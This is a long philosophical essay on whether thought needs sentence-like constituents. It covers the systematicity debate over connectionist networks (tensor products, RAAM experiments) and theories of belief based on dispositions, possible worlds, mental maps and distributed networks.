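The network still adds the same matrix, Mary ⊗ patient, whenever Mary is the one loved, whether by John or by Bill. It can also recover her filler vector, (0, 1), from either role. But no stored pattern for Mary stays the same across roles. Her matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) when she is the agent, and (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) when she is the patient. Whether Mary is a constituent depends on whether a constituent has to be present in the state, or only recoverable from it by a procedure that works for every filler.

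In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin reject Smolensky's claim that distributed representations offer a way out of the dilemma. They hold that the parts of a representation must be present whenever the whole is. A written sentence about Mary contains the word "Mary", but their central objection is that a network can be in the state for the whole sentence without being in the state for Mary. They call the components of the network's vector "imaginary" and argue that, because these components are not actually present, they cannot affect the network's processes or explain why its abilities are systematic.

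They also objected that a vector has no unique set of components. For example, let **x** = (0.6, 0.8) and **y** = (−0.8, 0.6). Then **x** ⊗ **x** + **y** ⊗ **y** has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the same matrix that represented "John loves Mary" above. Nothing in the matrix marks John and Mary as its fillers instead of **x** and **y**. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that classical symbols have the same problem. The string "Jack loves Jill" also divides into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical machine avoids that division only because its designer built it to respond to the spaces. Similarly, the wiring of a tensor product network determines which fillers it reads out. This seems right, but it means that nobody can identify the constituents of a state without knowing how the rest of the system uses it.

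The objection about causes is harder to answer. Smolensky separated what explains the network's behaviour from what causes it. He held that the units and connections cause the behaviour, according to laws about activity that symbolic rules only approximate, while the symbolic description explains why the results are systematic. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarises a later version of the theory, in which mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees, the branching diagrams that show how a sentence divides into phrases. Fodor thought this still didn't work. A classicist would be dissatisfied because a code for a tree need not have the tree's branches as parts. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, offers what he calls a partial answer to Smolensky's sixty-seven-page reply to him and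 Fodor.

Smolensky may have conceded more than he needed to. Reversing the two numbers in each row of the original matrix for "John loves Mary" produces the matrix for "Mary loves John". The same operation exchanges agent and patient for any two fillers, without extracting either of them. If Bill's vector had gone into the sentence in place of Mary's, the output would have been "Bill loves John". The filler makes a predictable difference to the result, which on many accounts of causation is enough to make it a cause. Hadley, a computer scientist who wrote about the exchange, likewise argued that constituents can be causally effective in networks as well as in classical systems. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that the whole state is the cause and its components are a way of describing it, but the disagreement would then be about what counts as a cause, and no longer about whether the network's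 operations are sensitive to structure.

### Concatenative and functional compositionality

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder clarified this disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. A representation is *concatenatively* compositional if it contains tokens of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. It is *functionally* compositional if general, reliable processes can build it from its parts and recover them, whether or not it contains tokens of them. Van Gelder argued that the classical approach requires concatenation, but that networks can have compositional representations without it and so be compositional without being classical.

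A numerical code like the one the logician Kurt Gödel devised can preserve a sentence's structure without containing separate symbols for its words. If John is 1, "loves" is 2 and Mary is 3, and these numbers are used in order as powers of the first three primes, "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250 and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No digit of 2,250 stands for John, but anyone can recover the sentence by factorising, because every whole number has only one set of prime factors. A machine could even check whether John is the subject without decoding the sentence, by testing whether the number divides by 2 but not by 4.

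Functional compositionality is a weak condition if it requires only that the parts be recoverable. A computer that compresses its files and unpacks them before every use satisfies it, but is still thoroughly classical. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) concedes that a network that always had to take a representation apart before using it would in essence be implementing a symbol processor. A real alternative would have to operate on the compressed representation directly.

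### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had designed a network that could learn such compressed codes, called a *recursive auto-associative memory*, or RAAM. In the version that Chalmers used, the network takes in three vectors of 13 numbers each and passes them through a middle layer of 13 units. Training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces all 39 numbers as its output. The activity of the middle layer is then a compressed code for the three items, which the second half of the network can decode. The code is the same length as the vector for a single word, so it can serve as one of the three inputs in another round. The network can therefore encode phrases inside phrases, in principle to any depth.

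In an experiment first published in 1990, Chalmers used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five names and five verbs gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He trained a RAAM on all 250 until it could encode and decode each of them. He then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 middle and 13 output units, to turn the compressed code of an active sentence directly into that of its passive.

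This second network was trained on 75 of the active–passive pairs. Chalmers tested it on the other 50 active sentences, using the RAAM to decode the results, and all 50 were correct. He also trained a network to turn passives into actives, and it was equally accurate. The first of these networks had not been trained on the 50 test sentences, so it must have picked up on something systematic in the codes rather than memorised pairs. Chalmers concluded that a network can carry out an operation that depends on a sentence's structure without extracting the sentence's parts. This conclusion contradicts Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that explicit parts are necessary.

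The perfect score is a real result, but it measures only the second network's generalisation to new sentences, because the RAAM had already learned to encode all of them. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on a random sample, it generalised only to a limited extent. Niklasson and Linåker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, attributed this to the word vectors. Chalmers had given each word its own unit, so the vectors for two names had no more in common than the vectors for a name and a verb. Niklasson and Linåker gave nouns and verbs distributed vectors that captured the characteristics of each class, and reached 100 percent generalisation after training on only 30 percent of the sentences. Much of the limitation therefore came from the word vectors rather than the RAAM, but part of the success depended on information about word classes that the experimenters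 had supplied.

Compressed codes can also lose details that a written sentence keeps. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, a set of lecture notes, describes a network that learned to read all the words of a short sentence from its code at once. After training on 50 encoded sentences, it decoded 81 percent of another 50 without error. Its mistakes usually replaced one noun with another or one verb with another, so the codes evidently preserved the grammatical pattern better than the identity of the words. In this respect the codes differ from classical symbols, since a written "dog" does not later turn into "cat", although people do make mistakes of this kind.

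The experiment also leaves open how the second network worked. Its codes may have had components for John and Michael even though it never produced a separate vector for either. Reversing the rows of a tensor product matrix also exchanges two fillers without extracting them, and both fillers are easy to identify in the matrix. Chalmers showed that a network can work without explicitly extracting constituents, but to show that it can work without constituents in any sense, he would have had to find out what in the codes the network was responding to.

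### Whether the original argument was sound

Some critics, including Chalmers, thought Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was faulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn had examined a network with one node per concept, shown that its representations had no compositional meaning, and said that spreading each concept over many units would make no difference. Chalmers objected that every network represents concepts with either single nodes or patterns, so the argument would rule out compositional meaning in all of them. But Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves agreed that a network can implement a classical computer, and the representations of such a network are compositional. Chalmers concluded that the step from single nodes to patterns must be wrong. A single-node network ties each concept to a fixed place, while a pattern for a concept can move or change with the concept's position in the sentence, which allows the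 network to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

Chalmers is right about that step, but his objection only partly weakens the argument. As he acknowledges, the argument can be read as being about any system that lacks classical constituents, which would exclude implementations of classical computers. He replies that the main premise would then assume the conclusion. Even so, the premise is a claim that can be tested against tensor products and RAAMs.

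Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for a classical mind rests on an inference to the best explanation, which he considers invalid, and that their claim that classical and connectionist theories are incompatible begs the question. The first objection has force because outperforming other explanations supports a theory only if they include the serious candidates, and in 1988 researchers had hardly begun to develop networks with structured representations. The second exposes a tension in Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, because if a network can implement a classical system, evidence that the mind is classical is not by itself evidence that it isn't a network. Antony still considers systematicity an important fact that connectionists must explain.

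Another response was to accept that networks implement classical systems and deny that this made them unimportant. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out that many connectionists had been trying to build structured representations, so the two sides could not be divided over structure. They argued that the disagreement was about autonomy, their term for the assumption that one can specify and explain thinking without reference to the hardware that carries it out.

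The brain's hardware restricts which methods it can use. Many researchers at the time estimated that neurons are so slow that a mental process lasting under a second can have only about a hundred sequential steps. One correct method of addition repeatedly subtracts 1 from the second number and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way takes a million rounds, yet most people do the sum in under a second. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, people cannot be using that method. A theory that describes only the rules would give no reason to exclude it.

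Chater and Oaksford's other main example is everyday reasoning. Someone who sees Fred walk past at nine in the morning infers that he is going to buy his newspaper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging Fred or if he is already reading the paper. A system of explicit rules would need a separate clause for each of endless exceptions. Networks with distributed representations partly avoid this problem. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections also makes it more likely to infer that gorillas do, because the patterns for the two animals are similar. A specific fact about gorillas can override this.

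The onion example is only suggestive, as Chater and Oaksford themselves say, and generalising by similarity is different from drawing valid conclusions. But their main point doesn't depend on the example. Two systems that follow the same rules can differ in their speed, their errors and how they cope with damage, all of which psychologists want to explain. So showing that a network implements a classical system doesn't show that psychology can ignore the network. Chalmers adds that recombination is only one aspect of the mind. Even if networks implemented the classical account of recombination, they might explain perception, memory, categorisation and motor control in their own way.

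### A classical machine with gaps

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky's account did not make systematicity necessary. They granted that he could wire a network so that it can represent *a*R*b* if and only if it can represent *b*R*a*. But he could just as easily wire one in which the ability to represent *a*R*b* went with the ability to represent something unrelated, such as "The Last of the Mohicans". In their view it is a law that minds are systematic, and a theory of the mind has to explain why they could not be otherwise. The classical theory supposedly does this, since it is "built into the Classical picture" that anyone who can think *a*R*b* can think *b*R*a*.

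Chalmers replied that the objection relied on the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes that to show that human systematicity is an accident. He thought the test should be whether a brain or network that developed under other reasonable conditions would still be systematic. A full connectionist theory would therefore have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. Chalmers claimed that researchers had identified the property but admitted that they had not explained why it develops. Guarini similarly argued that whether the objection applies depends on which architecture is meant. Connectionist architectures in general need not be systematic, but one that binds any filler to any role by the same operation must be. Hadley argued that systematicity is as necessary in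 some networks as it is in classical systems.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who developed his criticisms at length in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003), argued that neither side met the demand for necessity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his central example. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an alphabet of six symbols: John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program allows it to write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not "Mary loves John", "Jane loves John" or "Jane loves Mary". Its representations are compositional in the full classical sense, because every sentence it writes consists of reusable symbols with fixed meanings, yet it can represent John as loving Mary but not Mary as loving John.

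Aizawa's machine shows that compositionality doesn't guarantee any systematic relations, including that the same constituents can fill both positions in a sentence. Adding rules that apply to their own results doesn't ensure that constituents can fill both positions either. A machine that can put "not" in front of any sentence can represent the negation of any sentence it can represent, and the negation of that, without limit, but it may still be unable to write "Mary loves John".

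Aizawa compared such added assumptions to a hypothesis in ancient astronomy. Observers on Earth never see Mercury or Venus on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only by adding a hypothesis that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, it follows without an added hypothesis because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. A connectionist who just adds a property that makes networks systematic is in Ptolemy's position, and so is a classicist who adds a rule that every name can go in every place.

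Classicists could answer that their addition is modest. A grammar that puts John, Mary and Jane in one category, and lets any member of it occupy either position, is simpler than one with a separate restriction for each name. The program of Aizawa's machine looks contrived for this reason. But if simplicity counts as an explanation for classical systems, it also counts for tensor product networks, where a single binding operation covers every filler and every role, and a designer would have to add something to stop Mary from becoming an agent.

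The networks did not change many classicists' minds. *On being systematically connectionist (1994)* reports that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. Some philosophers sympathetic to the language of thought accepted the criticisms of the 1988 argument but still defended its conclusion. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the argument fails but holds that the examples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers do not refute its conclusion. On this view, some of the new networks have an unfamiliar kind of language of thought. This classification is reasonable, but it extends the classical hypothesis to thoughts whose component symbols are not physically present in them.

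### What remains of the dilemma

Smolensky's networks explain systematicity about as well as a classical grammar does, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that a network without classical constituents cannot explain it no longer holds. Both explanations rely on reusable ingredients, a uniform way of combining them, and the assumption that the ingredients can change places. Chalmers's experiment is weaker evidence against the charge, because training produced the codes and nobody identified which of their properties allowed the second network to generalise.

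The objection that a successful network merely implements a classical system is stronger, but whether it holds depends on what "classical" means. All of these networks relied on states that had something in common to achieve recombination. Smolensky used the same vector for John in every role, and the RAAM used the same word vectors and connections for every sentence. Smolensky's networks are classical if a classical system only needs reusable ingredients and processes that respond to how they combine. Fodor and McLaughlin also required the ingredients to be present as tokens whenever the whole is. Under that definition, Smolensky's fully distributed networks are not classical, so classical systems are not the only ones that can explain systematicity. Classicists can adopt either definition, but they cannot use the looser one to count Smolensky's networks as classical and the stricter one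 to deny that his constituents exist.

The choice also matters for belief, because the argument from Evans's Generality Constraint to inner constituents assumes that structured abilities need recurring inner parts. A tensor product network with overlapping roles is a counterexample to this assumption if the parts must be present in each state, but not if the system only has to be able to recover them or respond to them. Smolensky also chose his roles and fillers by hand, so his networks show what is possible, but whether a network would arrive at such a scheme through training alone was a question for later experiments.

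## Theories of belief that do without sentence-like parts, 1978 to 2023

Fodor's inner sentences and Smolensky's tensor products are rival explanations of why thoughts recombine. A theory of belief, by contrast, is meant to explain what makes it true that someone believes, for example, that Paris is in France. Several philosophers have explained this without mentioning sentence-like parts, and even Fodor's own explanation depends on them less than one might expect.

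### Fodor's theory of belief

In "Propositional Attitudes" (1978), Fodor defended the representational theory of mind. According to this theory, a person believes that P if the person has an inner representation that means that P and plays the role typical of beliefs. Perception and inference produce such representations, which lead to further beliefs and combine with desires to cause actions. A desire that P is a representation with the same meaning in a different role. Philosophers often picture the roles as boxes, so a representation meaning *it is raining* may be in someone's "belief box" or "desire box".

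This definition does not mention constituents. A creature with one unstructured state for each thing it believed would satisfy the definition, provided the states had the right causes and effects. The language of thought is a further hypothesis about what the representations in the box are like.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the definition's requirement of a separate representation for each belief. In a review of *The Language of Thought* that he reprinted in 1978, he recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was accurate and helped predict the program's moves, but no line of its code had that content. People also believe countless things they have never considered, such as that wild zebras do not wear overcoats.

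Fodor replied in 1987 that a belief needs its own representation only when it acts as a cause in an episode of thinking. The program never uses the principle about its queen as a premise, so it doesn't need to represent that principle. A person who is asked about zebras can work out the answer from other beliefs. The reply is reasonable, but in making it Fodor concedes that someone can have a belief just by being ready to produce the right representation when needed. Dispositional theories treat all beliefs this way.

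### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Dennett based his own theory of belief on prediction. One can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by asking what a player who wanted to win and could see the board would do. Dennett called the last method the *intentional stance*. On his view, a system has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and its beliefs are those one attributes to it in making the best such predictions. He thought that someone who predicted a person's every movement from physics alone would miss a real pattern in what the person does, so he did not regard beliefs as convenient fictions.

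The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed a *dispositional* account in 2002, on which to believe that P is to match, closely enough, a stereotype of how people who believe that P tend to act, feel and think. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will tend to say so, take another route, feel surprised at seeing cars on it, and conclude that the bus will be late. In one of his examples, a man reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, then absent-mindedly drives towards it day after day. Because the man has some of the dispositions and lacks others, Schwitzgebel holds that he is in between believing and not believing, and that no hidden fact settles whether he believes the bridge is closed. On a theory that equates believing with storing a representation, the representation is either there or not, and the man's behaviour has to be explained by some failure to retrieve it.

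Neither Dennett nor Schwitzgebel makes any claim about constituents in his theory of belief. Both can accept that brains need elaborate inner structure to produce flexible behaviour. They would treat this as a discovery about how people manage to have beliefs, and they could still attribute beliefs to a creature that had them by some other means.

Ned Block raised a well-known objection to theories of this kind in 1981. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types its next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it would have no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

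Dennett's defenders can reply that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the person typing has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 40 turns. The table then needs replies for 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well must therefore generate its replies from something far more compact than such a table. This makes good conversation strong evidence of intelligence in practice, but Block's point was about what intelligence is, and a machine too large to build can still be a counterexample to a definition. Schwitzgebel can also answer that the machine seems to lack the feelings and private inferences that his stereotypes include along with speech.

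Block wrote about intelligence, but most people who share his reaction would also deny that the machine believes what it types. Still, the example gives little support to the view that belief requires constituents. The machine's stored representations have meaningful parts, since they are strings of words that recur throughout the table, but no process uses those parts because the machine only compares whole strings. A theorist who adds a condition on inner processing to rule the machine out can choose one that a system of maps or a tensor product network would also satisfy.

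### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

Stalnaker and David Lewis described beliefs by the possibilities they exclude. A person believes that P if P is true in every possible world that fits everything the person believes.

A house has three lamps, each on or off, so there are eight possibilities. Someone believes that the hall lamp is on, which leaves four possibilities, and that the kitchen lamp is on whenever the hall lamp is, which leaves two. The kitchen lamp is on in both, so the person already believes that it is on, without having made any inference.

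By the same reasoning, a person believes everything that follows from what they believe, because if *B* ⊆ *P* and *P* ⊆ *Q*, then *B* ⊆ *Q*. This is harmless in the case of lamps, but the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so everyone who knows the rules would believe the correct answer.

Stalnaker and Lewis replied that a person may have several separate bodies of belief. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so a single set *B* would have been empty, and he would have counted as believing everything. Lewis proposed that he had relied on different beliefs in different situations and had never put them together. This accounts well for people who fail to combine what they know, but it helps less with chess,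 because a player can have all the rules in mind at once and still not know who wins.

A theory with inner sentences avoids the problem easily, since putting one sentence in the belief box does not put its consequences there. But this advantage comes from having a separate vehicle for each belief, and those vehicles could be unstructured. A creature could be in the unstructured state that means P without being in the one that means Q, even if P entails Q. The objection is therefore a reason to seek an alternative to sets of worlds, but only a weak reason to think that beliefs have sentence-like parts.

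The possible-worlds theory describes the content of a belief and leaves open what kind of representation carries it. Camp (2018) points out in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that maps and pictures also divide possibilities into those that fit and those that don't, so on this conception they have propositional content as much as sentences do. A theorist who adopts it still has to explain why people use the same information differently when it comes in different forms, which requires an account of those forms.

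### Maps in the head

Many philosophers who reject inner sentences have proposed inner maps. The image comes from Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher of the 1920s, who described belief as a map by which we steer. A map of ten towns gives the distance between every pair, 45 distances in all, and moving one town changes nine of them. A believer with such a map would not need a separate representation for each distance. This helps explain how people can have so many beliefs they have never considered.

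Maps are also systematic, in that anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy can understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson used this fact in 1996 against the argument from systematicity. If maps explain systematicity as well as sentences do, systematicity is no evidence for sentences over maps. They also thought that maps have no basic units, because one can cut a map into many different jigsaw puzzles and has no reason to treat the pieces of any particular one as the smallest parts that are true or false.

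In *Mental Maps*, Blumson replies that this is no real alternative to Fodor's explanation, because maps have reusable parts too. The map of Sydney is part of the map of Australia and of the map of the world, and a mistaken cartographer could put it in Asia. Blumson argues that maps can even have rules that apply repeatedly to their own results. On a contour map, one rule gives the height of the innermost circle, and another makes each surrounding circle a fixed interval lower, however many circles there are.

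If Blumson is right, map theorists and Fodor agree that beliefs have constituents in the broad sense and disagree only about whether those constituents form sentences. This disagreement is smaller than the one over unstructured states, but it affects what a creature can believe.

### What a map cannot express

A sentence can apply almost any predicate to almost any subject, but maps and family trees are more restricted. Camp notes that placing a marker on a map always means that something is at that location. A family tree has branches within branches, like the grammatical structure of a sentence, but it can represent only ancestry and descent. Camp explains these restrictions by saying that maps and family trees combine their parts by a different principle than sentences do. She finds this more natural than treating them as sentences whose users happen to care about a single topic.

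Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, identifies another difference between maps and sentences. If a map has a symbol for mountains and the symbol doesn't appear in a region, readers conclude that the region has no mountains. The sentence "Ben Nevis is a mountain" implies nothing about whether anything else is one. Camp agrees that readers draw such conclusions from maps but finds the pattern weaker for informal ones. A sketch of the way to a party may show one petrol station, at the turning, and nobody infers that there are no others along the route.

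Maps can express some negative information, because an empty space can mean there is no lake there. But the space might also be empty because nobody has looked, and a map needs a further convention to tell these cases apart. A map also has no obvious way to deny a conjunction, such as the claim that there is both a lake and a tower. Leaving both out means that there is neither, which is a stronger claim than the denial.

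In *Thinking with maps* (2007), Camp considered how cartographers might extend their systems to express disjunctions and conditionals. Stripes or flashing lights could mark alternatives, so that a lake striped in two places is in one or the other. A solid colour could mark the "if" part of a conditional and stripes the "then" part. She later added that such devices work through the meanings of the markers, whereas in a sentence the order of combination also affects the meaning. Each independent disjunction on a map would also need its own kind of stripe, to show which alternatives belong together.

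A map can show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun only by placing that person somewhere, at least in relation to other things. It cannot directly represent the claim that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun. A cartographer could put a gun marker beside every red-shirt marker and rely on readers to assume that there are no other red shirts. But the map would then also show where all these people are, which is information the general statement does not include. Sentences such as "everyone who is carrying a gun is standing next to someone who owes money to a man in a blue shirt" are even harder to represent on a map.

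A creature could get around some of these limits by keeping several maps and treating each as a possibility. It would represent "The lake is in the north or in the south" with two maps, and discard one if it learned that the lake is not in the north. This amounts to the possible-worlds theory with a map for each world, and the number of maps grows quickly. If ten independent yes-or-no questions are open, the creature needs 1,024 maps, while a sentence can leave a question open by not mentioning it.

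People have general beliefs, so their beliefs cannot all be ordinary maps, but this does not show that a creature with only maps has no beliefs. In *Cognitive maps and the language of thought*, Rescorla discusses robotics models of navigation in which a system computes over maps whose structure is geometric rather than logical. He concludes that rational thinking is possible in a medium without logical form. An animal that used such a map to find its way home, and corrected the map after a mistake, would have states that are accurate or inaccurate and that guide what it does, which is nearly all the representational theory requires.

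### Networks that judge seventeen propositions

A map contains something that represents each town, but some neural networks seem to contain nothing that corresponds to any particular belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs.

Their argument starts from what they take to be the everyday conception of belief, which they call *propositional modularity*. Beliefs have meanings, cause other beliefs and actions, and are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one at a time and that one can be active while another is idle. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service.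 Either fact would show that the butler is lying when he says he slept at the hotel and came back on that train. On this conception, there is usually a fact about which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The first eight digits of each input encoded the animal and the last eight the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. The network also generalised to propositions outside the training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

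Such a network, with every input unit connected to every hidden unit, has 68 weights and five biases, which are adjustable constants that shift the activity of the hidden and output units. Any judgement uses many of these numbers, and each number contributes to many judgements. In older models of memory, each proposition had its own node, and a researcher could delete one and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues found no such separate parts in their network. They thought it made no sense to ask whether its representation of "Dogs have fur" had played a part in its judgement about cats.

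They trained a second network in the same way with a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the added fact. Each network could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature, described in terms of weights and units, that would mark them as having a belief in common. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, about whom one can make general predictions, but on the network model they would be a miscellaneous collection.

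Differences throughout the second network are poor evidence that the fact about fish is spread throughout it, because networks usually start training with random weights, and two that start with different weights typically end up different even when they learn the same facts. A better test would add one fact to a network that had already learned the others and examine what changed.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks like theirs are the right account of human memory, and not just of the hardware on which some other kind of system runs, then beliefs do not exist, much as the fluid called caloric turned out not to exist when physicists explained heat as molecular motion. They take no position on whether such networks are the right account. They expect opponents of connectionism to argue instead that, since people obviously have beliefs, human memory does not work like this.

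Several replies address the networks themselves:

- **The network might have a hidden code.** A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that a discovery of this kind in their network would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to critics to show that it is likely. Much later, researchers tried to edit single facts in language models, which is one way of looking for such a code.
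- **The belief might be a pattern of activation.** Each proposition produces its own pattern in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such patterns are fleeting, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and have rarely thought about it.
- **The belief might be the lasting disposition to produce that pattern.** They accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate causes. The weights that give the network one disposition also give it the others, so nothing would make it true that Clouseau relied on the train and not on the hotel.

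The last exchange depends on how much everyday psychology assumes. Dennett and Schwitzgebel can say that what matters is how Clouseau would have reasoned had he thought the trains were running, and that this need not correspond to a separate inner item. Egan similarly denied that everyday psychology assumes anything about the mind's architecture. William Lycan suggested that "belief" may refer to an inner state that has only a few of the properties people ordinarily ascribe to it. Ramsey and colleagues object that by this standard chemists should have said that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, exists and is really oxygen. But they concede that nobody has a general rule for deciding whether a new theory shows that the things an old one described don't exist or only corrects mistakes about them. They call the decision a "judgment call", and theirs seems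 premature, because people could still explain most of what Clouseau does by what he believes, even though they would have to give up the idea that his inference always has one definite basis.

Propositional modularity also differs from compositional structure, because it requires beliefs to be separate from one another, not to have constituent parts. The organism with alpha and beta states has discrete states without constituents. The networks of Ramsey and colleagues had no discrete stored beliefs, but their inputs had constituents, since the same eight digits stood for dogs in every proposition about dogs. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows that belief requires separate states, and those states could lack constituents.

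### Animals that recombine only some of their thoughts

Evans's Generality Constraint would make being able to recombine concepts a condition of having thoughts, and animals are the hardest test for it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists require that concepts recombine freely. By that standard, an animal whose representations recombine only in part has something less than concepts, and perhaps something less than beliefs.

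Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the Generality Constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones are compatible with concepts in invertebrates. He asks whether the Australian digger wasp has the concept *three body lengths*. She builds a tower above the hole where she lays her eggs, and when it is three times as high as her body is long, she stops and starts on a bell-shaped top. Carruthers accepts that a concept must be a building block of thoughts, which excludes some measuring abilities that only resemble concepts.

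A bee might satisfy a weak version of the constraint but not a strong one. Suppose she can represent nectar to the north and water to the east, and also water to the north and nectar to the east. Her representations of nectar and north then recur in different combinations. This is enough for a weak constraint, which requires only that each concept combine with some others. She may still fail a strong constraint, which requires each concept to combine with every suitable concept she has. For instance, she might recognise a rival bee but be unable to represent the rival as being to the north.

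Carruthers had already argued in *On Being Simple Minded* that ants and bees have minds. Aguilera Dreyse (2011) disagrees in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, arguing that bees do not satisfy the Generality Constraint and that their representations do not meet the conditions for being one concept rather than another. The two sides disagree partly about bees and partly about how much recombination of concepts to require, and observing bees cannot settle the second question. People do not easily combine all their concepts either, so a constraint strict enough to exclude bees needs a justification that does not also exclude people.

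Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, keeps the constraint strict and draws a different conclusion. He argues from experimental evidence that certain mental states fail to recombine, and infers that their content is *nonconceptual*, meaning that a creature can represent it without having the relevant concepts. His main example is the rough sense of quantity that people share with pigeons and other animals. If an animal can tell two amounts apart only when one is at least a fifth larger than the other, it can represent 40 as less than 50, and 38 as less than 48. But it cannot represent 38 as less than 40, although that would only recombine elements it seems to have. One possible reply is that the animal represents only rough amounts, never exactly 38 or exactly 40. The two amounts would then be the same to it, and no combination would be missing.

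Beck holds that an animal can fail the constraint and still represent the world. Whether it has beliefs depends on whether beliefs need conceptual content, and dispositional theorists have little reason to say that they do. A pigeon that reliably chooses the larger pile, and changes its choice when the piles change, has many of the dispositions involved in believing that one pile is larger. Camp similarly argues from maps and family trees that many systems of representation lie between bare perception and full language, each with its own strengths and gaps. Asking whether animals have language-like thought or mere images therefore leaves out most of the possibilities.

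### Six marks of a language of thought

Later defenders of the language of thought stopped equating it with structure in general. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, accept that maps and images have structure too. They characterise a language of thought by six properties and argue, citing research on perception, infants, animals and automatic reasoning, that these properties tend to occur together.

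| Property | What it requires | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts for a thing and for each of its features, so that "square" can drop out of "pink square object" and leave the rest intact | Format |
| Role–filler independence | John is the same constituent as lover or as loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it | Format |
| Predicate–argument structure | The vehicle itself applies a predicate to an argument, giving something true or false | Format |
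| Logical operators | Separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | Format |
| Inferential promiscuity | Representations are available for inference automatically, without the help of natural language | Use, and so partly belief |
| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour | Content |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that many or all of the properties may be dispensable, and that a system can be more or less language-like in each. Maps fall short on role–filler independence, because moving a marker for a tree also changes the tree's represented position relative to everything else. The researchers say tensor products also fall short, because binding does not preserve the identity of the original elements. This repeats the earlier disagreement over whether a part must be present in the whole or only recoverable from it.

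Four of the properties describe how a vehicle is put together, and none of the theories of belief discussed here requires them. A belief must be something that can be true or false, but this doesn't require predicate–argument structure in the vehicle. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that a simple network could express that John smokes with one unstructured node. The structure they ask for in the vehicle goes beyond what it takes to have that content. Logical operators don't require structure inside each belief either. A system could infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A" even if A and B were maps, and such a mixed system would escape some of the limits on what maps can express.

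Only some beliefs require abstract content. A creature that could not represent bottles in general would have no beliefs about them, but it might still believe there is water behind the rock.

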